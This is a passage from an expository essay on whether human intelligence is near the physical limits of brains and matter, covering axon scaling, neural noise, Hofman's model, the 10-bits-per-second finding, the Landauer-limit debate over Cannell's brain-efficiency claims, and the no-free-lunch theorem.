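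Thicker axons conduct faster because current flows more easily along a wide fibre. But doubling the width of an axon without myelin raises its speed by only about 40%, while doubling its energy use and quadrupling its volume per millimetre. In axons with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, but doubling their width still quadruples their volume per millimetre.

If every length in a brain doubled, its volume would grow eightfold. Each axon would be twice as long, so it would have to conduct twice as fast for signals to arrive as quickly as before. An axon without myelin would have to be four times as wide to do this, which would give it 32 times its former volume. An axon with myelin would need only twice the width, which would give it eight times its former volume. Myelinated axons would therefore fill the same share of the brain as before, leaving no room for the extra wiring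 that more neurons would need.

Signals mostly take longer to cross larger brains, because few axons are thick enough to make up for the distance. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons have similar widths in large and small mammals, and that large brains only add a few thick ones. The widest it reports measured 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in a human and 6.5 in a monkey. Large brains also divide into specialised areas, which need fewer long-distance connections. According to the neurobiologist Mark Changizi, much of this specialisation is a way of coping with size and not a sign of greater intelligence.

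Folding helps too, since it brings distant parts of the cortex closer together. A mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have about 480 square centimetres of cortex, whereas a human brain has about 2,000. But more folds mean narrower folds, and the fibres have to pass through the opening at the base of each one. Hofman cites a calculation that the total area of these openings would peak at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice that of a human brain.

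### Thinner axons and false signals

Noise limits how thin axons can be, although thinner axons would leave space for more neurons and use less energy. An axon carries a pulse by opening ion channels, which are protein gates that let charged atoms through its membrane. Heat also makes these gates open and close at random.

The random openings average out when there are many channels. If each channel is open by chance 1% of the time, a stretch of axon with 10,000 channels will have about 100 open at any moment, give or take 10. A stretch with 100 channels will have about one open, give or take one. In a thin axon, a single open channel also changes the voltage more, and may set off a pulse that the neuron didn't send.

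The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to signal reliably at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six accidental pulses per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* puts the lower limit for reliable signalling at 80 to 100 nanometres, so the exact figure is uncertain. Stiffer ion channels would open by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to operate them.

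Shrinking the rest of the neuron causes similar problems. In the simulations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 2 micrometres across fired spontaneously about 30 times a second. They also had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power this firing.

### Energy and cooling

Neurons could also do more work by firing more often. Hofman reports an estimate, based on axon sizes and energy use, that the cortex's axons can sustain an average of 7 ± 2 pulses per second. Individual neurons can fire much faster for a while, but the brain's energy supply cannot support all of them doing so at once.

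The energy a brain uses ends up as heat. Hofman gives the brain's heat output as 15 watts, which matches the 320 kilocalories a day that an adult brain uses. Cochrane and his co-authors assumed 50 watts, which looks about three times too high. Either way, blood carries off most of the heat, so the question for a larger brain is how much of its volume blood vessels would fill.

In one model of brain cooling, blood vessels fill about a fourteenth of the brain, and this share doubles whenever the brain's radius doubles. After three doublings, it would be 57%. Under this model, cooling would allow about 250 times the present volume of working tissue. Heat would therefore limit only brains far larger than ours if neurons kept firing at their present rate, but the limit would be lower if every neuron fired more often. The food that a large brain needs was a heavy burden for foragers, which affected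 how human brains evolved but doesn't determine what is physically possible.

### Hofman's model of the largest useful brain

Hofman modelled how large a primate brain can usefully become, taking into account the growth of its wiring. The model uses the volumes of grey matter (cell bodies and local connections) and white matter in monkeys, apes and humans. If V is the brain's total volume, grey matter grows as V to the power 0.985 and white matter as V to the power 1.241. Doubling the brain's volume therefore multiplies grey matter by about 1.98 and white matter by about 2.36.

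Whatever remains belongs to the subcortical parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. Their volume is

R(V) = V − aV^0.985 − bV^1.241.

Setting a at about 0.503 and b at about 0.063 reproduces Hofman's main results. In cubic centimetres:

| Whole brain | Grey matter | White matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (human) | 632 | 505 | 263 |
| 3,575 | 1,591 | 1,618 | 366 |
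| 8,750 | 3,840 | 4,910 | 0 |

In the model, each extra cubic centimetre of brain at human size still adds about a tenth of a cubic centimetre to the subcortical parts. At 3,575 cubic centimetres they stop growing, and beyond that they shrink as the cortex and its wiring expand. The absolute bound is about 8,750 cubic centimetres, where the whole brain would be cortex. An animal at that bound would have no brain stem to keep it breathing, so none could come near it without a radically different brain layout.

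Hofman infers that processing power peaks at the turning point, since larger brains would be worse at integrating information despite having more cortical neurons. He estimates that modern humans have about two-thirds of the maximum processing power, although a human brain has 39% of the volume at the turning point. The estimate appears to come from the subcortical curve, where the human figure of 263 is 72% of the maximum of 366, or slightly less for a smaller human brain.

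Hofman's model has no separate measure of processing power and uses the size of the subcortical parts of the brain as a guide. This may be a poor guide, especially since Hofman himself treats the cortex as the key to intelligence and the cortex keeps growing past the turning point. Cochrane and his co-authors started from conduction speed and connectivity instead. According to Hofman, they found that the human brain is 20–30% below the optimum, which lies at about twice its present volume. It is mildly reassuring that two such different methods give roughly similar answers.

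Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. But if humans have two-thirds of the maximum processing power, a primate brain of the same design and two and a half times the size would have 50% more than a human brain. Assuming that more processing power brings more intelligence, Hofman's model can support the claim that humans are near the top for primates, but it also implies that a mind more intelligent than any human's is physically possible, even without a change of material or layout.

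The model also assumes that brain design stays constant. Its scaling exponents describe existing primate brains, and Hofman allows that new structures or greater specialisation could evolve. Cochrane's group made a comparable assumption when they measured intelligence by how much memory a brain can consult per unit of time and how much information it receives. They expressly left out whether the brain uses clever algorithms to choose a response, so two brains with the same hardware would score the same even if one reasoned far better.

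Even among brains made of neurons, design strongly affects how many neurons fit in a given mass. When a primate brain doubles in mass, it has roughly twice as many neurons, but a rodent brain has only about 60% more, because its neurons grow larger. Humans have 86 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain. A rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain if it followed the usual rodent pattern. Rodent axons also thicken as neurons are added. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* finds that their average calibre rises with the number of neurons to the power 0.318, so it about doubles when the number of neurons rises tenfold. A biologist who carefully extrapolated from rodents alone could have concluded that no animal of human size could have as many neurons as a human.

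Birds have yet another arrangement. Jost (2021), in *Biology, geometry and information*, points out that their brains are smaller and lighter than those of mammals but capable of comparable intelligence, and asks whether a radically different design might be better than any evolution has found. One reason for doubt, given by the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, is that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals, which may mean there is little room for improvement. This is decent evidence that the arrangement suits neurons, but weaker evidence that no better one exists, because natural selection can get stuck at a local maximum.

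### Ten bits per second

The constraints so far concern the brain's parts. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2024), Zheng and Meister measured the whole person's performance and found that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

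They calculate the rate as

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is the uncertainty about which action a person will take in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far, and it counts as noise. A typist may hold a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds, but the difference doesn't affect the text, so it adds nothing to I.

An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, compared with about 4.7 bits if the 26 letters were equally likely and independent. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, Markus Meister described this as the ability to produce any one of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second.

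Human information processing is slow even when finger speed doesn't limit it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying it means taking in 65 bits. One champion did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Rates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and 30–50 for recognising objects, so the headline figure of ten bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude.

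By one estimate, each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, so much of the reduction in information happens before the signal reaches the brain.

Critics say the measure leaves out most of what a nervous system does. In a published comment, summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

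*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* estimates that describing the body's posture ten times a second, using 14 joint groups with ten positions each, takes 14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second. Its author, Matt Angle, works for Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, and so has an interest in high data rates. The calculation also treats every joint group as free to take any position at any moment. Real postures are much more predictable, and many differences between them are irrelevant to what a person is doing, so this figure is not comparable with the typist's 10 bits per second.

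Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, but each decision sets off a lot of fine finger control, which the measure does not count. Jiang adds that all the estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so inner thought could still be faster.

Even for deliberate thought, 10 bits per second is not a ceiling on intelligence. Choosing one of 32 chess moves takes at most 5 bits, whether the move is brilliant or terrible. The measure records how many alternatives a person selects among, and says little about how good the selection is.

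The figure does not look like a limit on neurons either. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many findings about how monkeys make simple decisions, and they calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to control 5,000 flies. They do not know why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. They suggest that thinking may have inherited an architecture that first steered small animals towards food. Since an animal is in only one place, it needs to choose only one direction.

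If so, the bottleneck comes from how the brain happens to be organised. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, and a player who could examine a hundred lines at once would have a great advantage. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can bypass the speed limit. He may be right about human brains, but other arrangements of neurons, or of other matter, might not share the limit.

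### Limits on neurons and limits on matter

Each of these constraints combines a general principle with numbers specific to neurons. Signals take time to travel through any material, because nothing travels faster than light. But light crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, about 30 million times as fast as a pulse in a typical axon with myelin. The pulse is slow because ion channels have to open one after another along the axon's membrane, and other kinds of signal don't have to travel that way.

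The conflict between speed and space is far less severe for some materials than for neurons. One can imagine a human brain in which insulated copper wires replace only the long axons, with a device at each end to pass signals to and from the cells. A wire 1 micrometre thick, no wider than many axons, would carry a pulse across 10 centimetres in well under a microsecond. Nobody knows how to build such a brain, and it might not work much better than an ordinary one if delays matter little.

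Noise is a more general limit, which transistors face too. Laughlin traces the link between information, noise and energy to thermodynamics. When *The Physical Limits to Genius* appeared, the latest chips had features 14 nanometres across, and below about 10 nanometres a single stray boron atom could make a transistor unpredictable. Transistors thus become unreliable at roughly a tenth of the width at which axons do, or less.

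Cooling is a problem for any dense object that computes. If every length doubles and each cubic centimetre produces heat at the same rate as before, total heat production rises eightfold but surface area only fourfold. Nautilus describes the resulting difficulty for both chips and large animals. The constraints specific to animals are the narrow range of temperatures at which their cells survive and their reliance on blood to carry heat away. Wires also take up space in any such object, but their width depends on the material.

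Silicon computers have the same kinds of limits as organic brains, though the values differ. The astronomer Martin Rees therefore overstates the contrast in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he writes that organic brains may be close to their chemical and metabolic limits but that "no such limits constrain silicon-based computers".

The evidence about neurons supports the claim that humans are fairly near the best possible primate brain, to within about a factor of two, if the design stays the same. Extending this claim to everything physically possible would require showing that no other design or material does better overall. Someone could still argue that every faster material loses in energy efficiency or compactness what it gains in speed. For energy, at least, physics sets a definite minimum that the brain can be compared with.

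## Whether the brain is close to the limits of physics

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, so anything that erases a bit, whether a neuron or a transistor, must release some heat. If the brain already released about as little heat as its thinking requires, a brain made of another material could do no better on the same energy. Unlike the claims about neurons, this objection would apply to every kind of matter.

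### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer published the minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a machine resets it to 0 either way. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The reset reduces W from 2 to 1, so the cell's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy never falls, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding entropy S to surroundings at absolute temperature T costs an energy of TS, so erasing one bit releases at least

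E = kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reported the first measurement of this heat. The experimenters used a laser to trap a bead in a double well and tracked it as it moved from one side to the other.

A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore perform at most 20/(3 × 10⁻²¹), or roughly 7 × 10²¹, erasures per second. With Hofman's figure of 15 watts, the maximum is 5 × 10²¹.

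The brain's synapses are active far less often than that. Jacob Cannell, whose essay on the brain's efficiency started a long dispute, estimates that the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and that each passes on a signal about once every two seconds, for a total of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. A higher estimate, with 10¹⁵ synapses each passing on ten signals a second, gives 10¹⁶. The brain's power would be enough for between 700,000 and 70 million erasures per synaptic event.

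This looks extremely wasteful only if a synaptic event does no more than erase one bit. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used a larger unit, the floating point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, made up of many simpler logical steps. He found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ of these per second would be enough, with the right software, to match what the brain can do. If we take 10¹⁵ per second and suppose, for illustration, that each one needs 10,000 erasures, the brain uses only about 700 times the minimum energy. The difference between the two results comes entirely from how we describe the brain's work.

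### Cannell's case

Cannell thinks that, on a realistic description of that work, the brain is close to the limit. His claim is about conventional, irreversible computing, in which a machine throws away the energy of each signal after using it.

Cannell begins with reliability. Random heat can knock a bit into the wrong state, and if an energy E separates the right state from the wrong one, the chance of an error is about e^(−E/kT). With E at the Landauer limit, this is e^(−ln 2), or one half. With E at 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), it falls below one in 10¹⁶. He infers that reliably erasing a bit takes about 50 times the Landauer limit.

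Cannell then argues that a synapse does analog arithmetic. It multiplies an incoming signal by the synapse's strength and represents the result by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. If n particles cross on average, the random variation is about √n, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) requires √n to be about 256 and n to be about 65,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, which would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

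Wiring also uses energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of elements about a nanometre long, each of which must use 10⁻¹⁹ joules to pass on a bit. He estimates that the brain contains 10⁹ metres of fibre, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying about 10 bits per second. This gives 10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

| Description of the brain's work | Least power needed | Actual power (20 watts) compared with this |
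|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, one erasure each | 0.3 millionths of a watt | 70 million times |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10,000 erasures each | 0.03 watts | 700 times |
| Cannell's analog multiplications and wiring | up to 2 watts | 10 times |

Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a conventional computer of its size. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announced the results of a contest about his essay, he also holds that the brain is at the frontier of speed and memory bandwidth, so a conventional machine could improve one only by giving up some of another.

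### The replies

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil objected that Cannell had confused the energy needed to hold a bit steady with the energy that must become heat. When a machine erases a bit, it can recover some of the energy that held the bit steady.

A short calculation shows how erasure can be both cheap and reliable. Picture the bit as a particle that can sit in either of two wells, and suppose the machine lowers the wall between them and slowly raises the unwanted well. When that well is at height ε, the chance that the particle is still in it is 1/(1 + e^(ε/kT)). The machine does work only while the particle is in the well it is lifting, so the average work needed to reach a final height E is

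∫₀ᴱ dε/(1 + e^(ε/kT)) = kT[ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−E/kT))].

The average energy required never exceeds kT ln 2, however large E is. When E is 1 electronvolt, the erasure almost never fails, but the average energy required is still the Landauer limit, because the particle nearly always leaves the well before much energy has gone into lifting it.

Cannell disagreed in the discussion under *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, which analyses a procedure of this kind. He argued that an average over many trials reveals little about erasing one particular bit, and that moving the wall means moving other particles, which also takes energy. The reply was that the chance of success in each trial approaches certainty, and only the energy varies. The wall also moves in the same way every time, so its movement leaves no information to erase.

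Michael Frank, a specialist in energy-efficient computing whose work Cannell had quoted, explained in the same discussion that his statement about the higher energy requirement applied to conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding its signal energy. More complicated procedures can in theory come closer to kT ln 2, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out the possibly substantial energy needed to run the controls. Frank's comment supports the critic on what the laws of physics require and Cannell on what ordinary hardware does.

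There was a similar objection to the analog arithmetic. A digital multiplier doesn't have to erase more than the 16 bits of input to multiply two 8-bit numbers. Erasing them takes at least about 0.3 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's analog version uses about 6,500. Cannell dismissed the smaller figure because it ignores the switches and wires that a real multiplier needs, which he estimated at about 10,000 switches and 100,000 segments of wire. He may well be right that nobody could build a practical multiplier near the minimum, but that limit would come from known designs, not from thermodynamics.

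Cannell's account of wiring held up worst. Moving a bit does not erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Another critic, spxtr, calculated the losses in a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit for each millimetre, less than a hundredth of the lowest figure Cannell's account allows. Such a cable is far too thick for a brain or a chip, but a law of physics would have to hold for thick cables too. The physicist Steven Byrnes thought the mistake was to treat neighbouring stretches of a very short wire as holding separate bits that the wire must erase. When the voltage at one end changes, it changes along the whole wire almost at once.

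Cannell's figures do agree fairly well with the energy that wires on real chips use. Spxtr put this down to engineering constraints.

The organiser of the contest gave $150 each to Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested the cable test. The prizes rewarded new and substantial technical arguments, regardless of who was right, and the organiser judged them as a layman. Still, the debate left him "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view, though he had once been sympathetic enough to give a talk on it. He thought the account of wires as rows of tiny elements was probably invalid but found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

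Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and had sometimes left out the qualifier. He added that he had never ruled out a future device more efficient than a brain. With this qualifier, his thesis no longer supports the ambitious objection, which depends on a limit on everything physically possible.

### What physicists told Carlsmith

Carlsmith had already asked several physicists how the Landauer limit bears on the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute accepted about 10²² erasures per second as a rough upper bound. He thought a rigorous version would be a large research project, partly because the brain constantly takes in new information and never settles into equilibrium. He expected the true number to be far lower, since a neuron uses very complicated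 machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He had found that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, come within a factor of about 100 of the Landauer limit. He doubted that neurons come anywhere near that, though he did not claim to know.

Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is near the limit. Much of the brain's energy goes to keeping cells alive, and some biological signals use billions of molecules to convey about five bits. Jared Kaplan, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), thought the brain performs far fewer operations than the limit allows. He compared using the limit to estimate that number to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

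Cannell would answer that these physicists count too little work per signal, since the many molecules at a synapse provide precision. This is a fair point about synapses that need 8 bits of precision, but it assumes that thinking requires the operations that synapses perform. A comment under the contest announcement points out that Carlsmith was careful to estimate what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to match its performance, rather than how much computation the brain does. If another procedure reaches the same decisions with a thousandth of the multiplications, most of the energy used for multiplication is wasted, even if each multiplication is perfectly efficient.

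### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd describes a gate that avoids this loss. It has three inputs and three outputs, lets the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Since the gate also outputs those two bits, one could run it backwards to recover the inputs.

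*Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces this line of research from Landauer to the physicist Charles Bennett, who in 1973 began studying how to save energy by making more of an algorithm's steps reversible. Lloyd credits Bennett with showing that reversible steps are enough for any computation. Such a machine accumulates a record of its intermediate results, but it can copy out the answer and then run backwards, removing the record by reversing the steps that produced it instead of erasing it.

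Wolpert doubts that this escapes the limit. Reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and everything else it has stored, which he thinks cancels the energy saved. Riedel replies that in most interesting computations the intermediate results take up far more memory than the input and the answer. Suppose a problem has an input of 1,000 bits and a short answer, and an ordinary computer would discard a billion bits while solving it. A reversible machine would have to erase only about a millionth as many. Riedel seems to be right, at least for long calculations. Even for perception, where new data never stop arriving, erasing the billion bits that the senses take in each second would require only about 3 × 10⁻¹² watts.

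In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank said that the closest existing examples of such machines were simple oscillators. He thought the change to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers had solved the basic problems. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. The main difficulty is that faster operations tend to waste more energy. Frank knew of no fundamental limit on improving this trade-off but thought there might be one.

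Brains do not seem to compute reversibly. Frank pointed out that a reversible device can carry a signal by inertia, whereas neurons rely on diffusion, which always dissipates energy. He allowed that some slow chemical processes in the brain might be nearly reversible and might contribute to thinking, but there was no good evidence either way. So if reversible machines are physically possible, as they appear to be, the brain is far less energy-efficient than physics permits.

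### The outer bounds

Physics also limits how fast anything can compute, whether or not it erases bits. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where E is in joules and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass were available as energy (E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules). Dividing the energy among many parts working at once does not change this limit.

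The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar bound decades earlier, in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He conjectured that no system, "whether artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass, or 2 × 10⁵⁰ per kilogram. He reasoned that a machine has to represent information by distinguishable energy levels, and that quantum uncertainty limits how many it can distinguish in a given time. Lloyd notes that later physicists criticised Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation, so the derivation is doubtful, although the number is close to Lloyd's own.

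Even the generous count of 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second is more than 30 powers of ten below these bounds. Most of that gap is of little use for building a better mind. A kilogram of matter that used all its energy for computing would be what Lloyd (2002), in *The Computational Universe*, calls a nuclear fireball, and he accepts that people may never reach such limits. But the formula also applies to modest amounts of energy. With 20 joules, as much as a brain uses in one second, the limit is 1.2 × 10³⁵ operations per second. This energy has to be present in the machine but does not have to turn into heat. The speed limit is therefore far above the brain's estimated rate, and any ceiling at the human level would have to come from something else.

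Bremermann used his limit to argue that no physical system could master chess by listing every possible sequence of moves. There are about 10¹²⁰ such sequences, while a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the Earth's whole history, could process only about 10⁹³ bits. Good players, human or mechanical, therefore need methods that skip nearly all the possibilities, and a limit on processing speed does not show how good those methods can be.

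### Efficiency and ability

Even if Cannell is right and his limit applies to every possible machine, the brain would only be doing about as much computation per joule as anything could. Intelligence depends on what the whole system can do rather than on its efficiency, just as a racing car is faster than a cyclist even though it uses far more energy to travel the same distance.

At a given efficiency, the amount of computation a system performs is proportional to its power multiplied by its running time. A system as efficient as the brain but with 1,000 times its power would use 20 kilowatts and do 1,000 times as much work per second. If it used the extra power to run faster, it could do 50 years of human thinking in about 18 days. This is consistent with Cannell's own estimates. He estimates that a brain-like computer running at a million cycles per second, about 1,000 times as fast as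 a brain, would need around 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per square metre of surface as a 2021 graphics chip. He lists speed and the ability to grow beyond the size of a human brain among the advantages that artificial minds would have.

The laws of physics allow a thinking system to use more than the brain's 20 watts. Efficiency also does not limit how long a system can last. A person who stayed healthy for 500 years could learn several professions thoroughly and work on problems that now take longer than a career, while using no more power than anyone else.

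Better methods can also achieve more with the same number of operations. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 additions. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer in two steps. Even if each step is as efficient as physics allows, someone who knows the second method can solve hundreds of such problems while someone using the first solves one. People already differ in this way. Einstein could solve problems that most people couldn't, though his brain presumably used about as much power as theirs.

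If brains were close to optimally efficient, a conventional machine limited to 20 watts could not perform many more synapse-like operations than a person does. This matters for an animal or a robot that has to carry its own energy supply. But it would show that human intelligence is the highest possible only if no thinking system could use more power than a brain, which is false, or if extra power, time and better methods would not increase intelligence. The second assumption might be true if human intelligence were already as high as intelligence can go.

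## Whether intelligence has a scale with a highest point

The claim that human intelligence is the highest possible assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Some critics deny this, so in their view no mind, human or otherwise, is the highest. David Deutsch doubts the assumption for a different reason. He thinks that only one threshold matters, that people have already crossed it, and that other minds could surpass them only in speed and memory.

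### Minds without a ladder

Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that if intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as octopuses, parrots, squirrels and gorillas from least to most intelligent. Zoologists have tests for many abilities, but none produces such a ranking. Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though squirrels are dim in other ways. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". Machines as a group have overtaken people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of artificial minds, writing that "no one entity will do all we do better".

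More radically, Desmond and Haslam's *What is intelligent life?* lists slime moulds, ants, border collies and ChatGPT among the candidates for intelligence, and raises the possibility that none of them has it. If the word covers unrelated abilities, then asking for the most intelligent possible mind is like asking for the most athletic possible animal, which has no single answer because cheetahs excel at sprinting and whales at diving.

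Kelly also asks why humans could not be at the maximum, setting aside the objection that intelligence is not a single dimension. But that objection does not support a human maximum, because if minds cannot be ranked in a single order, humans cannot rank highest.

Chalmers had already restated his argument without relying on the notion of intelligence, using particular cognitive capacities that can be compared between systems. He was arguing that machines would design ever better machines, so he needed a capacity, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of it. But for the physical question, one can pick any capacity, such as proving theorems, and ask whether physics allows more of it than any human has.

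Without a single scale of intelligence, the claim that humans are at the maximum becomes many smaller claims, one for each capacity, and several of them are false. To use Kelly's examples, calculators are better than people at arithmetic, and squirrels, if he is right about them, are better at remembering hiding places.

A mind far ahead in one capacity might not be ahead in others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, but Chalmers warns that capacities that go together in humans may not do so in other systems. He defines a weak kind of link between capacities. Capacity G loosely tracks capacity H in a class of systems if, for any level y of H, there is a level x of G such that every system in the class with more than x of G has more than y of H. Arithmetic does not loosely track conversation among machines in general, because a calculator cannot converse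 however fast it does sums. But Chalmers points out that the link only needs to hold within one class, such as systems with a particular architecture.

Whole minds are harder to compare, but some comparisons are still possible. Suppose each mind has two scores, one for remembering places and one for reasoning. A human scores 5 on both, and a squirrel scores 9 on remembering places and 2 on reasoning. If both abilities count equally, the squirrel is ahead by 11 to 10. If reasoning counts double, the human is ahead by 15 to 13. Nothing in nature fixes the weights, so which of the two is more intelligent depends on the weights somebody chooses. But a third mind that scores 6 on both is ahead of the human whatever the weights are.

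This relation is called dominance. If sᵢ(c) is how well a configuration c does at task i, then c dominates a human h when

sᵢ(c) ≥ sᵢ(h) for every task i, and sᵢ(c) > sᵢ(h) for at least one.

The definition does not require a single scale of intelligence. Some possible mind could dominate the human mind even if, in most pairs of minds, neither dominates the other, as with humans and squirrels.

Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do all we do better comes close to saying that nothing will dominate humans. It has some force, because dominance gets harder as the number of abilities grows. If another mind had an independent 50% chance of beating us at each of 100 abilities, its chance of beating us at all of them would be about 1 in 10³⁰. But abilities are rarely independent, since many draw on the same resources. Kelly's list of minds that might seem superior to ours begins with one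 "like a human mind, just faster in answering". If it could wait when waiting was better, such a mind would do everything at least as well as its human original, and would do better whenever time was short. A slightly faster copy of any given person would therefore dominate that person, if physics allows such a copy, as the comparison of axons with copper wires suggests. Matching the best human in every field at once is much harder, though no single person does that either.

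### No free lunch

Kelly also cites an engineer's maxim that nothing can be best in every respect. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel builds a fuller argument on this idea in an essay published on The Intrinsic Perspective, which he wrote in 2017 and later updated. He supports it with a theorem by William Macready and David Wolpert.

The theorem concerns search. A problem f gives a score to each of a finite number of possible solutions. An algorithm tries m different solutions in turn and may use the scores so far to choose the next one. For any two algorithms a and b, and any list of scores d,

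Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. Averaged over all problems, the two algorithms are equally likely to get any given scores, good or bad. Hence the name "no free lunch": an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

For example, three bushes, A, B and C, stand in a row, and each either has fruit or does not. Two foragers each have time to check two bushes, and both start with A. The first goes to B if A has fruit and to C if it does not. The second does the opposite. The table gives the number of fruiting bushes each forager finds.

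| Bushes with fruit | Next door after success | Next door after failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals are equal because, whatever the forager found at A, B and C each have fruit in exactly half of the remaining cases, so no method of choosing between them, however clever, can change the total.

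But real fruit tends to grow in patches. Suppose the middle bush always matches at least one of its neighbours. This rules out two rows of the table, the one with fruit only on B and the one with fruit only on A and C. Over the remaining six rows, the first forager finds 7 fruiting bushes and the second finds 5. The foragers tied earlier only because the average gave full weight to the two arrangements that don't occur in this world.

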